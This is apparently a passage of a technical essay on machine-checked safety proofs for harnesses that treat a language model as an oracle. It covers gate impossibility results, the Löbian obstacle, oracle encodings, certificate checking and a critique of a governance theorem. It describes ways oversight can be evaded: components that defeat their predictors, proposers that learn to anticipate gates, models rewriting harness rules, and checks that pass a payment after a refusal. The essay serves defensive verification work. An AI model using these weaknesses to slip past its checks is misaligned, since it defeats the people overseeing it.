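The same problem arises when an agent proposes new versions of itself and an automatic gate accepts or rejects them. In the simplest model in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a program scores 1 if it stops on input 0 and returns 1, and 0 otherwise. Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove that, in this model, no gate that always finishes can accept every update that raises the score and no others.

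They acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but their proof constructs the update that defeats the gate. This candidate runs the gate on itself and returns 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, one can always write a program that works with its own text in this way. The gate therefore either accepts a program that scores 0 or rejects an improvement. Moser and colleagues formalised this result in Lean.

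The theorem still applies if the gate is randomised or its code is hidden. If a gate flips coins and errs with a probability of at most one third, an ordinary program can try every coin sequence and adopt the more probable verdict, which gives an exact gate again. Hiding the gate's code makes the defeating candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is no longer an algorithm.

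A time limit does help. If the score counts only what a program does in its first T steps, the gate can compute it exactly by simulating the candidate for T steps. A candidate that tried to run the gate would score 0, because the gate itself needs more than T steps. However, the gate can't account for anything a program does after step T. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that shows how much this can matter. The first version solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to score on any. Each update makes the program fast enough to score on one more task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5 and the number of tasks solved has fallen from 10 to 5, even though the gate has evaluated every update correctly according to the time-limited score.

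Gumbau Mezquita (2026) is more pessimistic in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He grants that a fixed, finite system can be verified, at least in principle, but proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. He infers that lasting safety can be certified automatically only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

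The inference holds for a certifier that must handle every self-modifying system, but not for a system designed to keep some part fixed. The owner of the payment account could retrain the language model every night, and the proof about the balance would remain valid because it never depended on the model. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts such containment as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness, but the account owner may be glad to make it.

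### Predicting a component that can see the prediction

A separate argument for opacity concerns self-prediction. Suppose the payment harness contains a predictor that forecasts, before each round, whether the component will propose a payment. If the component can also run the predictor, it can propose nothing whenever the forecast is a payment, and 1 unit whenever the forecast is no payment. By doing so, it makes every forecast wrong, however much work goes into the predictor.

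*On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* states a general form of this argument as a theorem: "No physical computer is predictable to itself." This is because a computer's prediction can't be the opposite of itself. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a design for an experiment. A controller sends a single photon through an optical device, and one setting determines which of two detectors clicks. The predictor receives a full description of the experiment and must forecast which detector will click by a deadline. The controller runs the same predictor on the same description, then chooses the setting that makes the other detector click. The contradiction comes from the self-reference, not from quantum physics.

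The component needs two things to do this, one of which is access. In the experiment, the controller must be able to run the predictor and pass its forecast to the setting within the same run. Wani and colleagues show that blocking this path removes the contradiction, and that engineers can still log the description, audit it or use it to configure later runs.

The component also needs enough time to finish running the predictor before it must answer. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* concludes that every universal predictor is too slow for some tasks, including predicting its own fastest actions.

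None of this prevents an outside observer from predicting a component. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that an observer, Alice, needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict what he will do. She can keep her prediction in a sealed envelope until he has acted, so that he cannot read it and then do something else.

The builder of a harness largely controls whether both conditions hold. A language model may well satisfy them if it can run code and has a copy of the predictor, but it does not if it sees only invoices. But secrecy may not last. Moser and colleagues note that a proposer can learn to anticipate a gate from its past acceptances and rejections.

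The argument identifies a kind of component that cannot be predicted exactly, but it doesn't show that a self-governing system must contain one. The payment harness doesn't need a predictor because it checks the actual proposal, which the component can no longer change. Even a component built to contradict every prediction must propose one of the five amounts that the proof covers.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

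Research on self-improving AI has studied the same shift from predicting one choice to proving something about every choice. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. If the agent could predict exactly what its successor would do, the successor would hardly be more intelligent.

*Arbital's Vingean reflection* illustrates the point with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, and this gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win. For formal work, Arbital gives the rule that one should speak of a successor's actions only inside quantifiers. The agent does not try to prove "my successor will do a". It tries to prove

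∀a. (successor_does(a) → safe(a))

The claim is that whatever the successor does is safe. A proof about a harness has the same form, with the oracle's replies in place of the successor's actions.

The payment harness checks every proposal itself, but a successor acts on its own, so the first agent has to rely on the successor's reasoning for its guarantee. One obvious design is a successor that acts only when it has proved, from the same axioms as the first agent, that its action is safe. The first agent then needs just one more principle, which is that any action the successor has proved safe is safe.

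Löb's theorem makes that principle unavailable. Write Prov(P) for "these axioms prove P". For any consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, the theorem is that if they prove Prov(P) → P, they already prove P. The argument is short:

1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if Prov(S), then P".
2. Suppose that the axioms prove S. Then they prove "if Prov(S), then P". They also prove Prov(S), because one can check a proof by arithmetic. Together these give a proof of P. The axioms are strong enough to establish this whole argument, so they prove Prov(S) → Prov(P).
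3. By assumption they prove Prov(P) → P. So they prove Prov(S) → P, which is equivalent to S.
4. Now that they prove S, they also prove Prov(S), and with step 3 they prove P.

An agent that could prove "whatever my axioms prove is true" could also prove that 0 = 1. For a particular action, the agent can prove "if my successor proves this safe, it is safe" only when it can already prove the action safe. But a more intelligent successor is useful because it can find proofs that the first agent could not. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

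The problem also arises outside formal arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and proposes two logics that avoid this. Unconditional trust also fails. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes agents that trust their future selves this way and put off a task forever, because at every moment they can leave it until later.

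The first agent could insist on a successor with weaker axioms, whose soundness it can prove, but then each generation would have weaker axioms than the one before. A more promising response is to stop requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It also sketches conditions under which expected-utility maximisers preserve their properties over time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

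A harness meets the obstacle only if it starts to rely on proofs in general. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying systems should require a proof with each modification, so that people can still prove things about the whole system. In the payment account, the language model might propose a new rule for approving payments, along with a proof that the rule never lets the balance fall below zero. A fixed checker would examine the proof before the harness adopted the rule. Löb's theorem does not prevent the harness from adopting any individual rule in this way.

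To prove that every rule the harness will ever adopt is safe, however, we need the premise that whatever the checker accepts is true. We can't prove that premise from the checker's own axioms, so we have to assume it, which makes the checker part of the trusted base. A fault like the one that let Rocq users prove "False" would let the model install any rule. For an account this small, the harness could avoid the assumption by requiring each rule to be a table of the payments permitted at each of the eleven possible balances, and checking every entry itself.

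## How an oracle stands for a component in a formal proof

Alan Turing introduced oracles in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He imagined an ordinary computing machine that could query an oracle on certain questions and always receive the right answer, even to questions that no algorithm can answer, such as whether a given program ever stops. He did not explain how the oracle worked, except to say that it could not be a machine. Theorists still use oracles this way to find out which problems would become solvable if some other problem were.

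A proof about a self-governing system uses an oracle to stand for the part of the system about which it assumes as little as possible. Like Turing's machine, the program sends the oracle a question and continues with whatever comes back, but here the proof does not assume that the answer is right.

The two uses are easy to confuse. McCann extends a register machine, a very simple model of a computer, with an instruction that calls a language model, and proves that the extended machine is strictly more expressive. This means that programs can issue a new kind of request, because his proof puts calls to a model in a separate class from every other request. It does not mean that the machine can compute more, as it would in Turing's setting, and it gives no reason to think that a language model can answer questions that programs cannot.

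### For every oracle

The central theorem about a system with an opaque component usually has this form:

∀O. ∀r. (r is a run of the system with O → r satisfies the policy)

In words: whatever the oracle O may be, every run of the system with O satisfies the policy. In the payment account, O supplies the proposals. Suppose that the harness pays a proposed amount a from a balance b only if a ≤ b − 2, and otherwise pays nothing. If the account starts with at least 2 units, we can prove that it has at least 2 at the start of every round and never falls below zero:

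1. Assume that b ≥ 2 at the start of a round.
2. If the harness pays, it leaves b − a, which is at least 2. If it refuses, it leaves b, which is also at least 2.
3. The bank debits at most 2, so the balance is still at least 0.
4. The credit of 2 brings the balance back to at least 2, and the next round starts as this one did.

The model appears in this argument only as the letter a, so the owner can retrain or replace it without changing the proof. The theorem holds for a better model, a worse one, or one following instructions that an attacker hid in an invoice.

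The proof allows the bank less freedom. Step 3 fails if the bank can take 3 units, so the proof relies on the limit of 2. A stated assumption like this about a component's behaviour is called a contract.

The order of the quantifiers matters too. The theorem is about one harness, which its builders fix before anyone chooses the oracle. "For every oracle there is a safe harness" is a much weaker claim, since someone who knew all of a model's future replies could write a harness that was safe only with those replies.

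### Functions, relations and distributions

"For every oracle" has no exact meaning until we decide what kind of mathematical object an oracle is. There are three common choices.

| Encoding | What the oracle is | What happens if the program sends the same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|
| Function | One fixed answer for each prompt | It gets the same answer both times |
| Relation | A set of possible answers for each prompt, any of which may come back at each call | It may get two different answers |
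| Distribution | A probability for each possible answer to each prompt | It gets different answers with some definite probability |

A function is the most convenient choice, because proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean work with functions in the mathematical sense. For a language model, however, it can lead to a valid proof of something false about the running system. Let ask(p) be the model's answer to the prompt p, and suppose that a programmer has left some test code in the harness:

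1. Set x to ask(p).
2. Set y to ask(p).
3. If x = y, apply the usual check to x.
4. If x ≠ y, pay 4 units without a check.

If ask is a function, both calls to ask(p) return the same value, so x = y and the program never reaches the payment in line 4. This reasoning works for every function, so a proof assistant will accept the theorem "for every oracle, the harness never pays without a check". But a deployed model that samples its answers may propose 3 units at the first call and 1 at the second. The harness then pays 4 units without a check, and an account with 2 units falls to −2. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably prevent the answers from differing.

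The proof contains no faulty step. It covers every function, but the deployed model is not a function of its prompt.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) shows that the same thing can happen in real proof-assistant code. Programmers often write verified software in Rocq (formerly Coq), translate it into the programming language OCaml, and link it to ordinary OCaml code. Monniaux and Boulmé declare an outside function f, define z as the result of testing whether two identical calls to f return the same value, and prove that z is true. They then link f to a counter that goes up by one at each call, so z is false when the program runs.

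*Embedding Untrusted Imperative ML Oracles into Coq Verified Code* (Boulmé and Vandendorpe, 2019) gives a subtler example (the "ML" in the title is a family of programming languages). Its outside function tests whether its input is stored at a particular memory address. Two separately stored copies of the number 1 are the same object in Rocq's logic, but the function returns "true" for one and "false" for the other.

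CompCert, the verified C compiler, declares several outside routines as functions in this way. One is the register allocator, which chooses which program variables to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that the allocator uses global variables, so running it twice might give different results. They think it unlikely that CompCert would call it twice and go wrong because the results differed, but add that "it is not obvious that this cannot happen".

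### Allowing a different answer at each call

Boulmé and Vandendorpe avoid the problem by treating an outside call as a computation that may return any of several values. They write k ⇝ a for "the computation k may return a", and define

wlp(k, P) = ∀a. (k ⇝ a → P(a))

The name stands for "weakest liberal precondition". The formula means that every value k may return has the property P. To prove that the test code never pays without a check, we would now have to prove

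∀x. ∀y. (ask(p) ⇝ x ∧ ask(p) ⇝ y → x = y)

This is false if ask(p) can return any text, so the proof attempt fails here, which gives the programmer a chance to notice line 4.

Much can still be proved about a program that calls an unknown function. In one of Boulmé and Vandendorpe's small examples, the program adds 1 to the natural number that the function returns, so the result is always greater than 0. Proofs about harnesses work the same way, since the guarantee comes from what the surrounding code does with the reply.

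The relation has some drawbacks. Monniaux and Boulmé report that proofs take more effort than with plain functions, and that any code that calls such a computation has to adopt the same style, so CompCert would need extensive rewriting. A wlp theorem also covers only calls that return, so it still holds if the model never replies and no invoice gets paid.

A relation also gives no protection if the declared type of the answer includes a condition that the running program doesn't check. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a constant that the Rocq code declares to be a number below 10 and that the programmer links to the OCaml value 11. The translation to OCaml discards the condition, so the program can enter a case that the proof had ruled out. A typo can do more damage. If someone writes "a natural number below 0" instead of "below 10", no such number exists, and Rocq will then accept a proof of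 any statement. For the payment account, it is safer to declare that the model returns text and to include the code that turns this text into one of the five amounts in the verified harness.

We can also keep the oracle a function by giving it more than the prompt as input. In the verified compiler CakeML, the oracle that represents the outside world has an internal state. *Theory Ffi* in the Archive of Formal Proofs defines this oracle as a function from that state and the program's message to a reply and a new state. If the program sends the same message twice, the oracle is in a different state the second time, so its reply may differ. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) uses an oracle that maps the whole trace so far to the next choice. The trace grows between two identical questions, so the answer may change here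 too.

For claims about single runs, quantifying over all stateful oracles is as strong as using an unrestricted relation, which allows any answer at each call. If the replies in a run were a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, an oracle that holds that list as its state and returns the next item at each call produces the same run. *Theory Ffi* includes an oracle of this sort. Conversely, the unrestricted relation already allows any reply a stateful oracle can give.

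Some claims compare two runs, and for these an explicit oracle is more useful than a relation. A cryptographic program is constant-time if an attacker cannot learn its secrets from how long it takes or which memory it uses. If the program makes arbitrary choices, two runs may differ because they chose differently, which reveals nothing about the secrets. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* therefore has an oracle make the choices and requires two runs with the same oracle and the same public data to leak the same information. The account's owner could similarly state that the harness must make the same payments when it receives the same replies, even if the password stored next to it is different.

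A distribution is the most faithful of the three encodings because language models sample their answers. It is also the only one that can express how often the harness makes an unchecked payment. Suppose the model proposes 3 units with probability 0.9 and 1 unit with probability 0.1, independently at each call. The two answers in the test code then differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the harness makes an unchecked payment in 18% of rounds.

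If the rule must never fail, however, probabilities add nothing to the theorem. If some finite series of replies leads to a violation, a distribution that gives each of those replies a positive probability also gives the violation a positive probability. A rule that holds with certainty for every distribution must therefore hold for every series of replies. McCann leaves probabilities out of his model. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) need them in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* because their LLMbda calculus concerns what an agent's behaviour reveals about secrets, which depends on how likely each outcome is.

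### Worst-case and favourable choice

When several answers are possible, a theorem has to settle which of them count. Under worst-case choice, the policy must hold for every answer. Under favourable choice, one good answer is enough. (Computer scientists often call these demonic and angelic choice.)

Under favourable choice, we could "verify" a harness that pays every proposal without checking it. The proof would only need to show that some series of replies keeps the balance at zero or above. If the account starts with 2 units, such a series exists, because the model might propose 0 in every round. The same reasoning would verify any system that could avoid failure by luck. A safety theorem about an opaque component therefore needs worst-case choice, which wlp expresses.

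Under worst-case choice, if a computation has no possible answers, every claim about all of its answers is true. Boulmé and Vandendorpe use this for a routine that stops the program with an error. The routine never returns, so one can prove anything about its return value, which is harmless because no code runs afterwards. But if somebody accidentally places contradictory conditions on the language model's answer, such as requiring an amount to be both above 4 and at most 4, every safety theorem about the harness becomes vacuously true. Monniaux and Boulmé's remedy for impossible declarations, proving that at least one permitted answer exists, also works here.

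Favourable choice is still useful for showing that a harness is not too strict. For example, the claim "Starting from a balance of 10, some series of replies gets an invoice for 4 units paid" is false of a harness that refuses everything and true of the one that applies a ≤ b − 2. The claim supplements the safety theorem but can't replace it.

### Oracles for the outside world and for other threads

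Engineers were using oracles in verified software long before language models. *The verified CakeML compiler backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) proves that a compiled program behaves like its source code, even though both may read files or receive messages whose contents nobody knows in advance. The proof represents the outside world as an oracle and gives both programs the same one. The theorem is that the compiled program exchanges the same messages with the oracle as the source program would, though it may stop early if it runs out of memory.

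That exception is broad enough that a compiler whose programs all ran out of memory immediately would satisfy the theorem. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to show that their compiler's programs do not behave this way. A harness that refuses every payment also satisfies its safety theorem.

The CakeML theorem also assumes that the real outside world matches the oracle and does not change the program's region of memory. The oracle can give any reply, so a file may contain anything, but the outside world must affect the program only through its replies. The equivalent assumption for a language model is easy to break. If the model can run commands on the computer that hosts the harness, it may be able to rewrite the rule a ≤ b − 2, and an oracle that only returns answers cannot represent that ability.

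In *Oracle Semantics for Concurrent Separation Logic*, Hobor, Appel and Zappa Nardelli use an oracle to stand for a program's other threads, which run at the same time and share its memory. When a thread waits for a lock, the oracle supplies the memory state in which the thread resumes, which accounts for everything the other threads did in the meantime. One can then reason about a single thread while knowing almost nothing about concurrency. This saved the researchers work. According to *Oracle Semantics for Concurrent Separation Logic (Extended Version)*, they obtained the rules for sequential code simply by adapting an existing machine-checked proof.

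### Propose and check

If a proof assumes nothing about an answer, the surrounding system can rely on the answer only after checking it. This works well when a good answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Boulmé and Vandendorpe give CompCert's register allocation as an example. Finding a valid allocation is an NP-complete problem, and an unverified OCaml routine does it. Checking an allocation is easy, and only the checker has a proof. The theorem about a checker has the form

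∀x. ∀c. (check(x, c) = true → spec(x, c))

where x is the problem, c is the proposed answer and spec is the property we want. The formula does not mention where c came from. Programmers can therefore tune or replace the allocator without proving anything again.

Boulmé (2021) calls the approach "formally verified defensive programming" and describes using it to schedule a processor's instructions, analyse programs and solve logical puzzles. The approach takes little proof effort because the checker is usually much simpler to reason about than the routine that finds the answers.

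A language model could play the same role in the payment account. Suppose the owner wants to spend exactly 8 units and has a hundred unpaid invoices. Depending on the amounts, finding a set that adds up to 8 may take a long search, but when the model proposes a set, the harness only has to add up the amounts and confirm that each invoice is on the list.

The reply "no such set exists" is harder to check because there is nothing to add up. Programs that solve logical puzzles have the same problem. They can show that a puzzle has a solution by giving it, but they need a separate record of their reasoning to show that it has none. Boulmé and Vandendorpe's verified checker, SatAnsCert, handles both kinds of claim, and most such systems need the oracle to supply evidence for a claim that no solution exists. Without that evidence, the harness has to treat "no such set exists" as "the model did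 not find one".

Checks can also catch errors in an oracle that stores data. A program that computes Fibonacci numbers can save time by storing earlier results. Boulmé and Vandendorpe consider a faulty store with a single cell, which answers every lookup with the first result it received. In their design, each stored result carries its input and a guarantee that the result is correct for that input. When the store returns a result, verified code compares this input with the one the program looked up and stops the program if they differ, so the faulty store can't make the program return a wrong number.

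This design relies on OCaml's type checker, which ensures that the store can only return results it received. A language model returns text and can attach any label to it. To get the same protection, a harness has to keep the labels itself or recompute the information they contain.

The oracle and the checker do not have to run at the same time. *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof* (2015) describes an "offline untrusted oracle", which writes its results to a file for a verified program to check later. Recording the answers also avoids the risk that a repeated query gets a different answer, because reading the same entry of an unchanged file always gives the same result. The payment harness can avoid the same risk by storing each round's reply.

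### Certificates for a language model's output

Several projects from 2026 apply this pattern to language models. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), the model proposes actions in a fixed format, and a small program based on Lean proofs permits or blocks each one. Koomullil attempts only computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification given the system's inputs. He distinguishes this from semantic verification, which would show that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct.

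In one of Koomullil's experiments, on a controlled file system, the checked program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions he injected, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden text patterns, and it blocked no legitimate deletions. The proofs that link an agent's steps together depend on no extra axioms, so they are about as strong as Lean proofs get. A third of the unsafe actions still passed because the required conditions did not cover them, which left the program well short of his 95% target. He argues that the failure is informative because people can see from the log which conditions need extending. That is an advantage over an unexplained score, but it helps only after someone has recognised the action as unsafe.

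Some of Koomullil's other certificates rely on the judgement of a learned component. One blocks an answer if the retrieved documents contradict too much of it, which requires splitting the answer into separate claims and deciding whether each document supports or contradicts them. Koomullil calls such judgements "oracles" and lists five kinds as named assumptions in the Lean code. The payment theorem holds "for every oracle", meaning whatever the oracle returns, but his certificate supports its conclusion about the answer only if the oracle judged correctly. In his test on a public set of questions, the certificate caught every injected contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of sound answers to catch as many contradictions. He finalized the test protocol after revising his hypotheses in earlier versions, so an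 independent repetition would be useful.

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, call their version "proof-carrying output". An authority publishes a requirement φ that a program can decide. Given a signed input x, the AI system returns an output y and a machine-checkable proof that φ(x, y) = 1. Before acting on the output, the user records a cryptographic commitment in a ledger that nobody can alter. The commitment covers the question, the specification, the output, the proof, the time and the version of the checker, so an auditor can later confirm what the user relied on. The researchers built three examples, on tax calculations, self-driving vehicles and the reasons for recommendations.

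Avni and colleagues exclude free prose, the authenticity of the input and the correctness of the specification. If an employer signs a statement with the wrong salary, the system can prove that it calculated the tax correctly from that salary, but the taxpayer will still pay the wrong amount. If the authority leaves an allowance out of φ, every certificate will still be valid, but every affected taxpayer will pay too much. Unlike the proof alone, the ledger makes it easier to establish who supplied the wrong figure or rule.

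The pattern has also been applied to large programs. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports that a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for verification. People supervised the agent but wrote none of the code. An automatic prover proved 49,280 separate facts about the code, and supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying such code by hand. Several critical defects still escaped the proofs. A theorem about a checker makes it irrelevant who wrote the code only for the properties the specification covers, so the code's author and reviewers still matter for everything else.

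### When real code replaces an idealised oracle

Cryptographers use another kind of oracle in proofs, and they have found that things can go wrong when a real component replaces it. Many cryptographic schemes use a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string that looks random. In the random oracle model, the proof replaces this function with an oracle chosen uniformly at random from all possible functions. Every party, including the attacker, can query the oracle for its output on any message, but nobody can look inside it. The designers prove that the scheme is secure in this model, then build it with an ordinary hash function, whose code anyone can read.

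Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, show that this last step can fail. Suppose the designers intend to use a particular hash function f. Consider a party that does the following:

1. Receive a message m.
2. Ask the oracle for the value of m.
3. If the answer equals f(m), reveal the secret key.

A random oracle with 256-bit answers returns f(m) with probability about 1 in 10^77, so the party is secure in the ideal world. In the real system, f replaces the oracle, so the answer always equals f(m) and the party reveals its key to the first person who sends a message.

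Canetti and colleagues prove that choosing the hash function at random from a large family after the designers have finished, and then publishing its description s, does not solve this problem in general. Their main idea is a scheme that treats the message x as the description of a function f_x and reveals the key if the oracle's answer to x equals f_x(x). A random oracle almost never returns that value. But once the system uses f_s as the oracle, an attacker can send s itself and the answer will be f_s(s), which makes the scheme reveal the key. To make a single scheme insecure with every family, they add short proofs that let the party holding the key verify a long computation quickly.

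They call these schemes "unnatural" and do not claim that any scheme in use has the flaw. *On the Hardness of Massively Parallel Computation* (2020) notes that the method remains well accepted and that standard systems have relied on it for years. The counter-examples refute the more specific belief that a proof in the random oracle model rules out flaws in the design itself and leaves only weaknesses in the chosen hash function.

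The failure is possible because security in this model is an average over all functions. A scheme can therefore be secure for almost every function but insecure for every function that a practical program can compute. Those functions are a tiny share of the total. For example, there are 256^256 = 2^2,048 functions from 8-bit inputs to 8-bit outputs. Fewer than 2^1,001 programs are at most 1,000 bits long, so these programs compute less than one in 2^1,047 of the functions. For inputs of realistic length, the share that practical programs can compute is far smaller.

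A theorem that holds for every oracle has no hidden exceptions. If we tried to prove that the party above never reveals its key, whatever the oracle returns, we would fail, because f is one of the oracles and it makes the party reveal the key. We would find the flaw before anyone built the system. A theorem that holds for every oracle also holds when an attacker has read the component's code. Someone who studies a language model's weights may find a prompt that makes it propose 4 units at the worst moment, but the proof about the account already covers a proposal of 4 at every moment.

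The real component must still belong to the class of oracles that the theorem covers. The harness that queries the model twice fails because its theorem covers all functions, but a sampled model isn't a function, since it can return different answers to the same query.

Cryptographers can't prove that a scheme that depends on its hash function for security is secure with every oracle, because one possible oracle returns a string of zeros for every message. Their proofs therefore have to assume that the oracle is good at something. The proof for the payment harness doesn't need this assumption, because the harness enforces its rule without help from the model. A theorem can hold for every oracle only if the rule it covers is enforced this way.

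## Machine-checked proofs about systems that call a language model

McCann has written about 12,000 lines of Rocq on systems that send every outside effect through a check. Garby and colleagues have designed LLMbda, a programming language for agents, and used Lean to prove limits on how far secrets and untrusted data can influence what its programs do. Both developments treat the language model as an oracle. The value of the theorems depends on their definitions, which can be weaker than their names suggest.

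### Programs as interaction trees

McCann represents a program as an interaction tree, which lays out everything the program might do. A tree has three kinds of node:

- Ret(v): the program stops and returns the value v.
- Tau(t): the program takes a silent step and continues as the tree t.
- Vis(e, k): the program makes a request e and waits. When the answer x arrives, it continues as the tree k(x).

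Because k gives a tree for each possible answer, the program has a branch for everything that could come back. The requests are McCann's directives. They come in 14 kinds, one of which, LLMCall, is a call to a language model. A program that asks the model for an amount and then pays it looks roughly like this:

Vis(LLMCall(prompt), λx. Vis(pay(x), λy. Ret(y)))

Here λx means "given the answer x". The tree contains a payment for every text the model could return, so a claim about the whole tree covers all of them. If the program calls the model twice, the second call has its own branches, and the two answers may differ even when the prompts are the same.

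A harness may run forever, so its tree may be infinitely deep, and ordinary induction does not work on it. McCann uses coinduction, which proves a tree safe by showing that its first node is acceptable and that every tree below it satisfies the same condition. This suits safety properties because any violation appears in a finite trace.

### The governance operator

A handler h turns each directive into actual input and output, for instance by sending the prompt over the network. The governance operator G wraps the handler. Given a directive, G(h) does the following:

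1. Run four checks in order (trust, permission, phase and a set of "pre-hooks"), stopping at the first "no".
2. If any check answers "no", loop silently forever.
3. If all four answer "yes", run h on the directive and keep the result r.
4. Make three records, named guardrails, provenance record and event broadcast.
5. Return r to the program.

McCann (2026), in *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution*, says he chose to represent a refusal as an endless loop because the loop fits easily into coinductive proofs and needs no special event. He concedes that this can obscure refusals in practice. His running system detects them with a timeout.

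The descriptions around the printed definition do not make clear that its guardrails stage comes after the effect, or that its checks do not receive the directive as an input. The operator ignores whatever step 4 returns, so an objection at that point cannot prevent anything. Each check carries only the name of its stage, and its "yes" or "no" comes from outside the tree, as the model's reply does. The theorems therefore hold for every policy, including one that approves everything.

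### The safety theorem

McCann defines safety with a predicate, gov_safe, which a tree either satisfies or does not. The predicate has a flag that is meant to record whether governance has authorised effects. The rules in McCann's *Mechanized Foundations* are:

| Next node | What the predicate requires |
|---|---|
| Return | Nothing |
| Silent step | The rest is safe with the same flag |
| Governance event (a check or a record) | For either answer, the rest is safe with the flag set to true |
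| Outside effect | The flag is already true, and for every answer the rest is safe with the flag still true |

A run starts with the flag set to false. A three-line lemma confirms that any tree beginning with an outside effect fails the predicate gov_safe. McCann calls these lines "the most important in the entire development", because without them gov_safe might be trivially true of every tree.

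The safety theorem is

∀h. ∀t. gov_safe(false, interp(G(h), t))

where interp(G(h), t) is the tree we get by replacing every directive in t with the steps that G(h) takes for it. In words: whatever the handler and whatever the program, the governed program satisfies gov_safe. The proof takes 213 lines of Rocq and considers each kind of node in turn:

1. If the program returns, there is nothing to show.
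2. If it takes a silent step, the rest of the tree is a case of the same theorem.
3. If it issues a directive, the four checks set the flag to true, which permits the handler's effects. A handler may perform any number of effects for one directive, possibly without end, so this part needs a second coinduction inside the first. The three records follow, and then the rest of the program is again a case of the same theorem.
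4. If a check refuses, the program enters the silent loop, which contains no effects.

None of these steps refers to a language model. To get a result about oracles, McCann translates the model-calling instruction of his extended register machine into an LLMCall directive. The translated program is a tree of directives. The safety theorem (Theorem 4.1) already covers every such tree, so his whole proof is "Again by Theorem 4.1".

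The oracle theorem treats a language model only as something a program can call, so the proof would be the same if the directive fetched a weather forecast. McCann's "governance invariance" result is that governance still holds when one program supervises another and a third supervises both. The explanation is similar. Programs at every level are trees of the same type, so the safety theorem applies to each of them directly.

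### What gov_safe leaves out

In the printed rules, any governance event sets the flag to true, even if the answer is "no", and no rule sets it back to false. Once the flag is true, every kind of node is acceptable. So gov_safe(true, t) holds for every tree t, and gov_safe(false, t) means only that no outside effect comes before the first governance event.

Consider a program that asks for permission, ignores the answer and pays 4 units:

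Vis(check, λb. Vis(pay(4), λy. Ret(y)))

1. The flag starts at false and the first node is a check, so the rest must be safe with the flag at true, for both answers.
2. Suppose that the answer b is "no". The next node is a payment, and the flag is true, so the payment is acceptable.
3. The program then returns, which is always acceptable.

The program satisfies gov_safe although it made a payment that the check had refused.

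Calling a language model creates a further problem, because the request is itself a directive that passes through the checks. The payment harness asks the model for a proposal at the start of each round, and the checks on the first request set the flag to true for the rest of the run. The predicate would then hold even if the harness paid whatever the model proposed for a thousand rounds without another check.

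McCann's operator does not allow this. It runs the handler only after four "yes" answers, and it starts the checks afresh for each directive. This is clear from the operator's definition, but the safety theorem does not state it. A programmer could delete the test in step 3, so that the handler ran regardless of the results of the checks, and still prove the same theorem, because the first check would still come before the first effect.

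Elsewhere in his development, McCann proves something closer to the intended property. He defines a function, modelled on the running system, that processes a list of directives, and proves that no input or output occurs when it denies a directive. This theorem would fail if the function acted after a refusal, but it doesn't apply to the general programs that the safety theorem covers.

*Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* gives a different definition under the same name. There, each check sets the flag to its result, and each outside effect resets it to false. This definition rejects the program that ignores a refusal. But McCann again states the safety theorem for any handler, and under this definition the theorem is false. A handler might carry out one directive by reading the account and then sending the payment. The read resets the flag, so the payment fails the predicate even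 though all four checks approved the directive. The theorem is true under the weaker definition, but it then guarantees less than a reader would expect.

The same paper calls a trace "well-governed" if every effect comes after at least one passing check. This excludes the payment after a refusal, unless an earlier check passed. A single approval at the start is still enough for every later effect.

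The Rocq source shows which definition the proof assistant checked. The company's GitHub account, mashin-live, lists a public repository of 548 theorems in 32 modules. McCann's papers report 454 theorems in 36 modules, so they may not describe the current code exactly. The definition in Safety.v is the place to start for anyone who intends to rely on the safety theorem.

### A stronger predicate

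A predicate that matches the operator more closely needs two changes to the model: every check and every effect must name the directive d for which it occurs. In place of the flag, we keep a set P of the checks that have passed. It starts empty and changes as follows:

1. A silent step leaves P as it is.
2. When a check at stage s for d answers "yes", we add the pair (s, d) to P. When it answers "no", we empty P.
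3. An effect for d is acceptable only if P contains all four checks for d. It leaves P as it is.
4. A record for d empties P.

The program that ignores a refusal now fails at rule 3, and so does the operator with its test deleted. The original operator should satisfy the predicate once its checks and effects carry the directive's name. Four approvals come before any effect, a refusal leads to the silent loop, the handler can perform as many effects as it needs, and the records clear P before the next directive. The proof could follow the same cases as McCann's.

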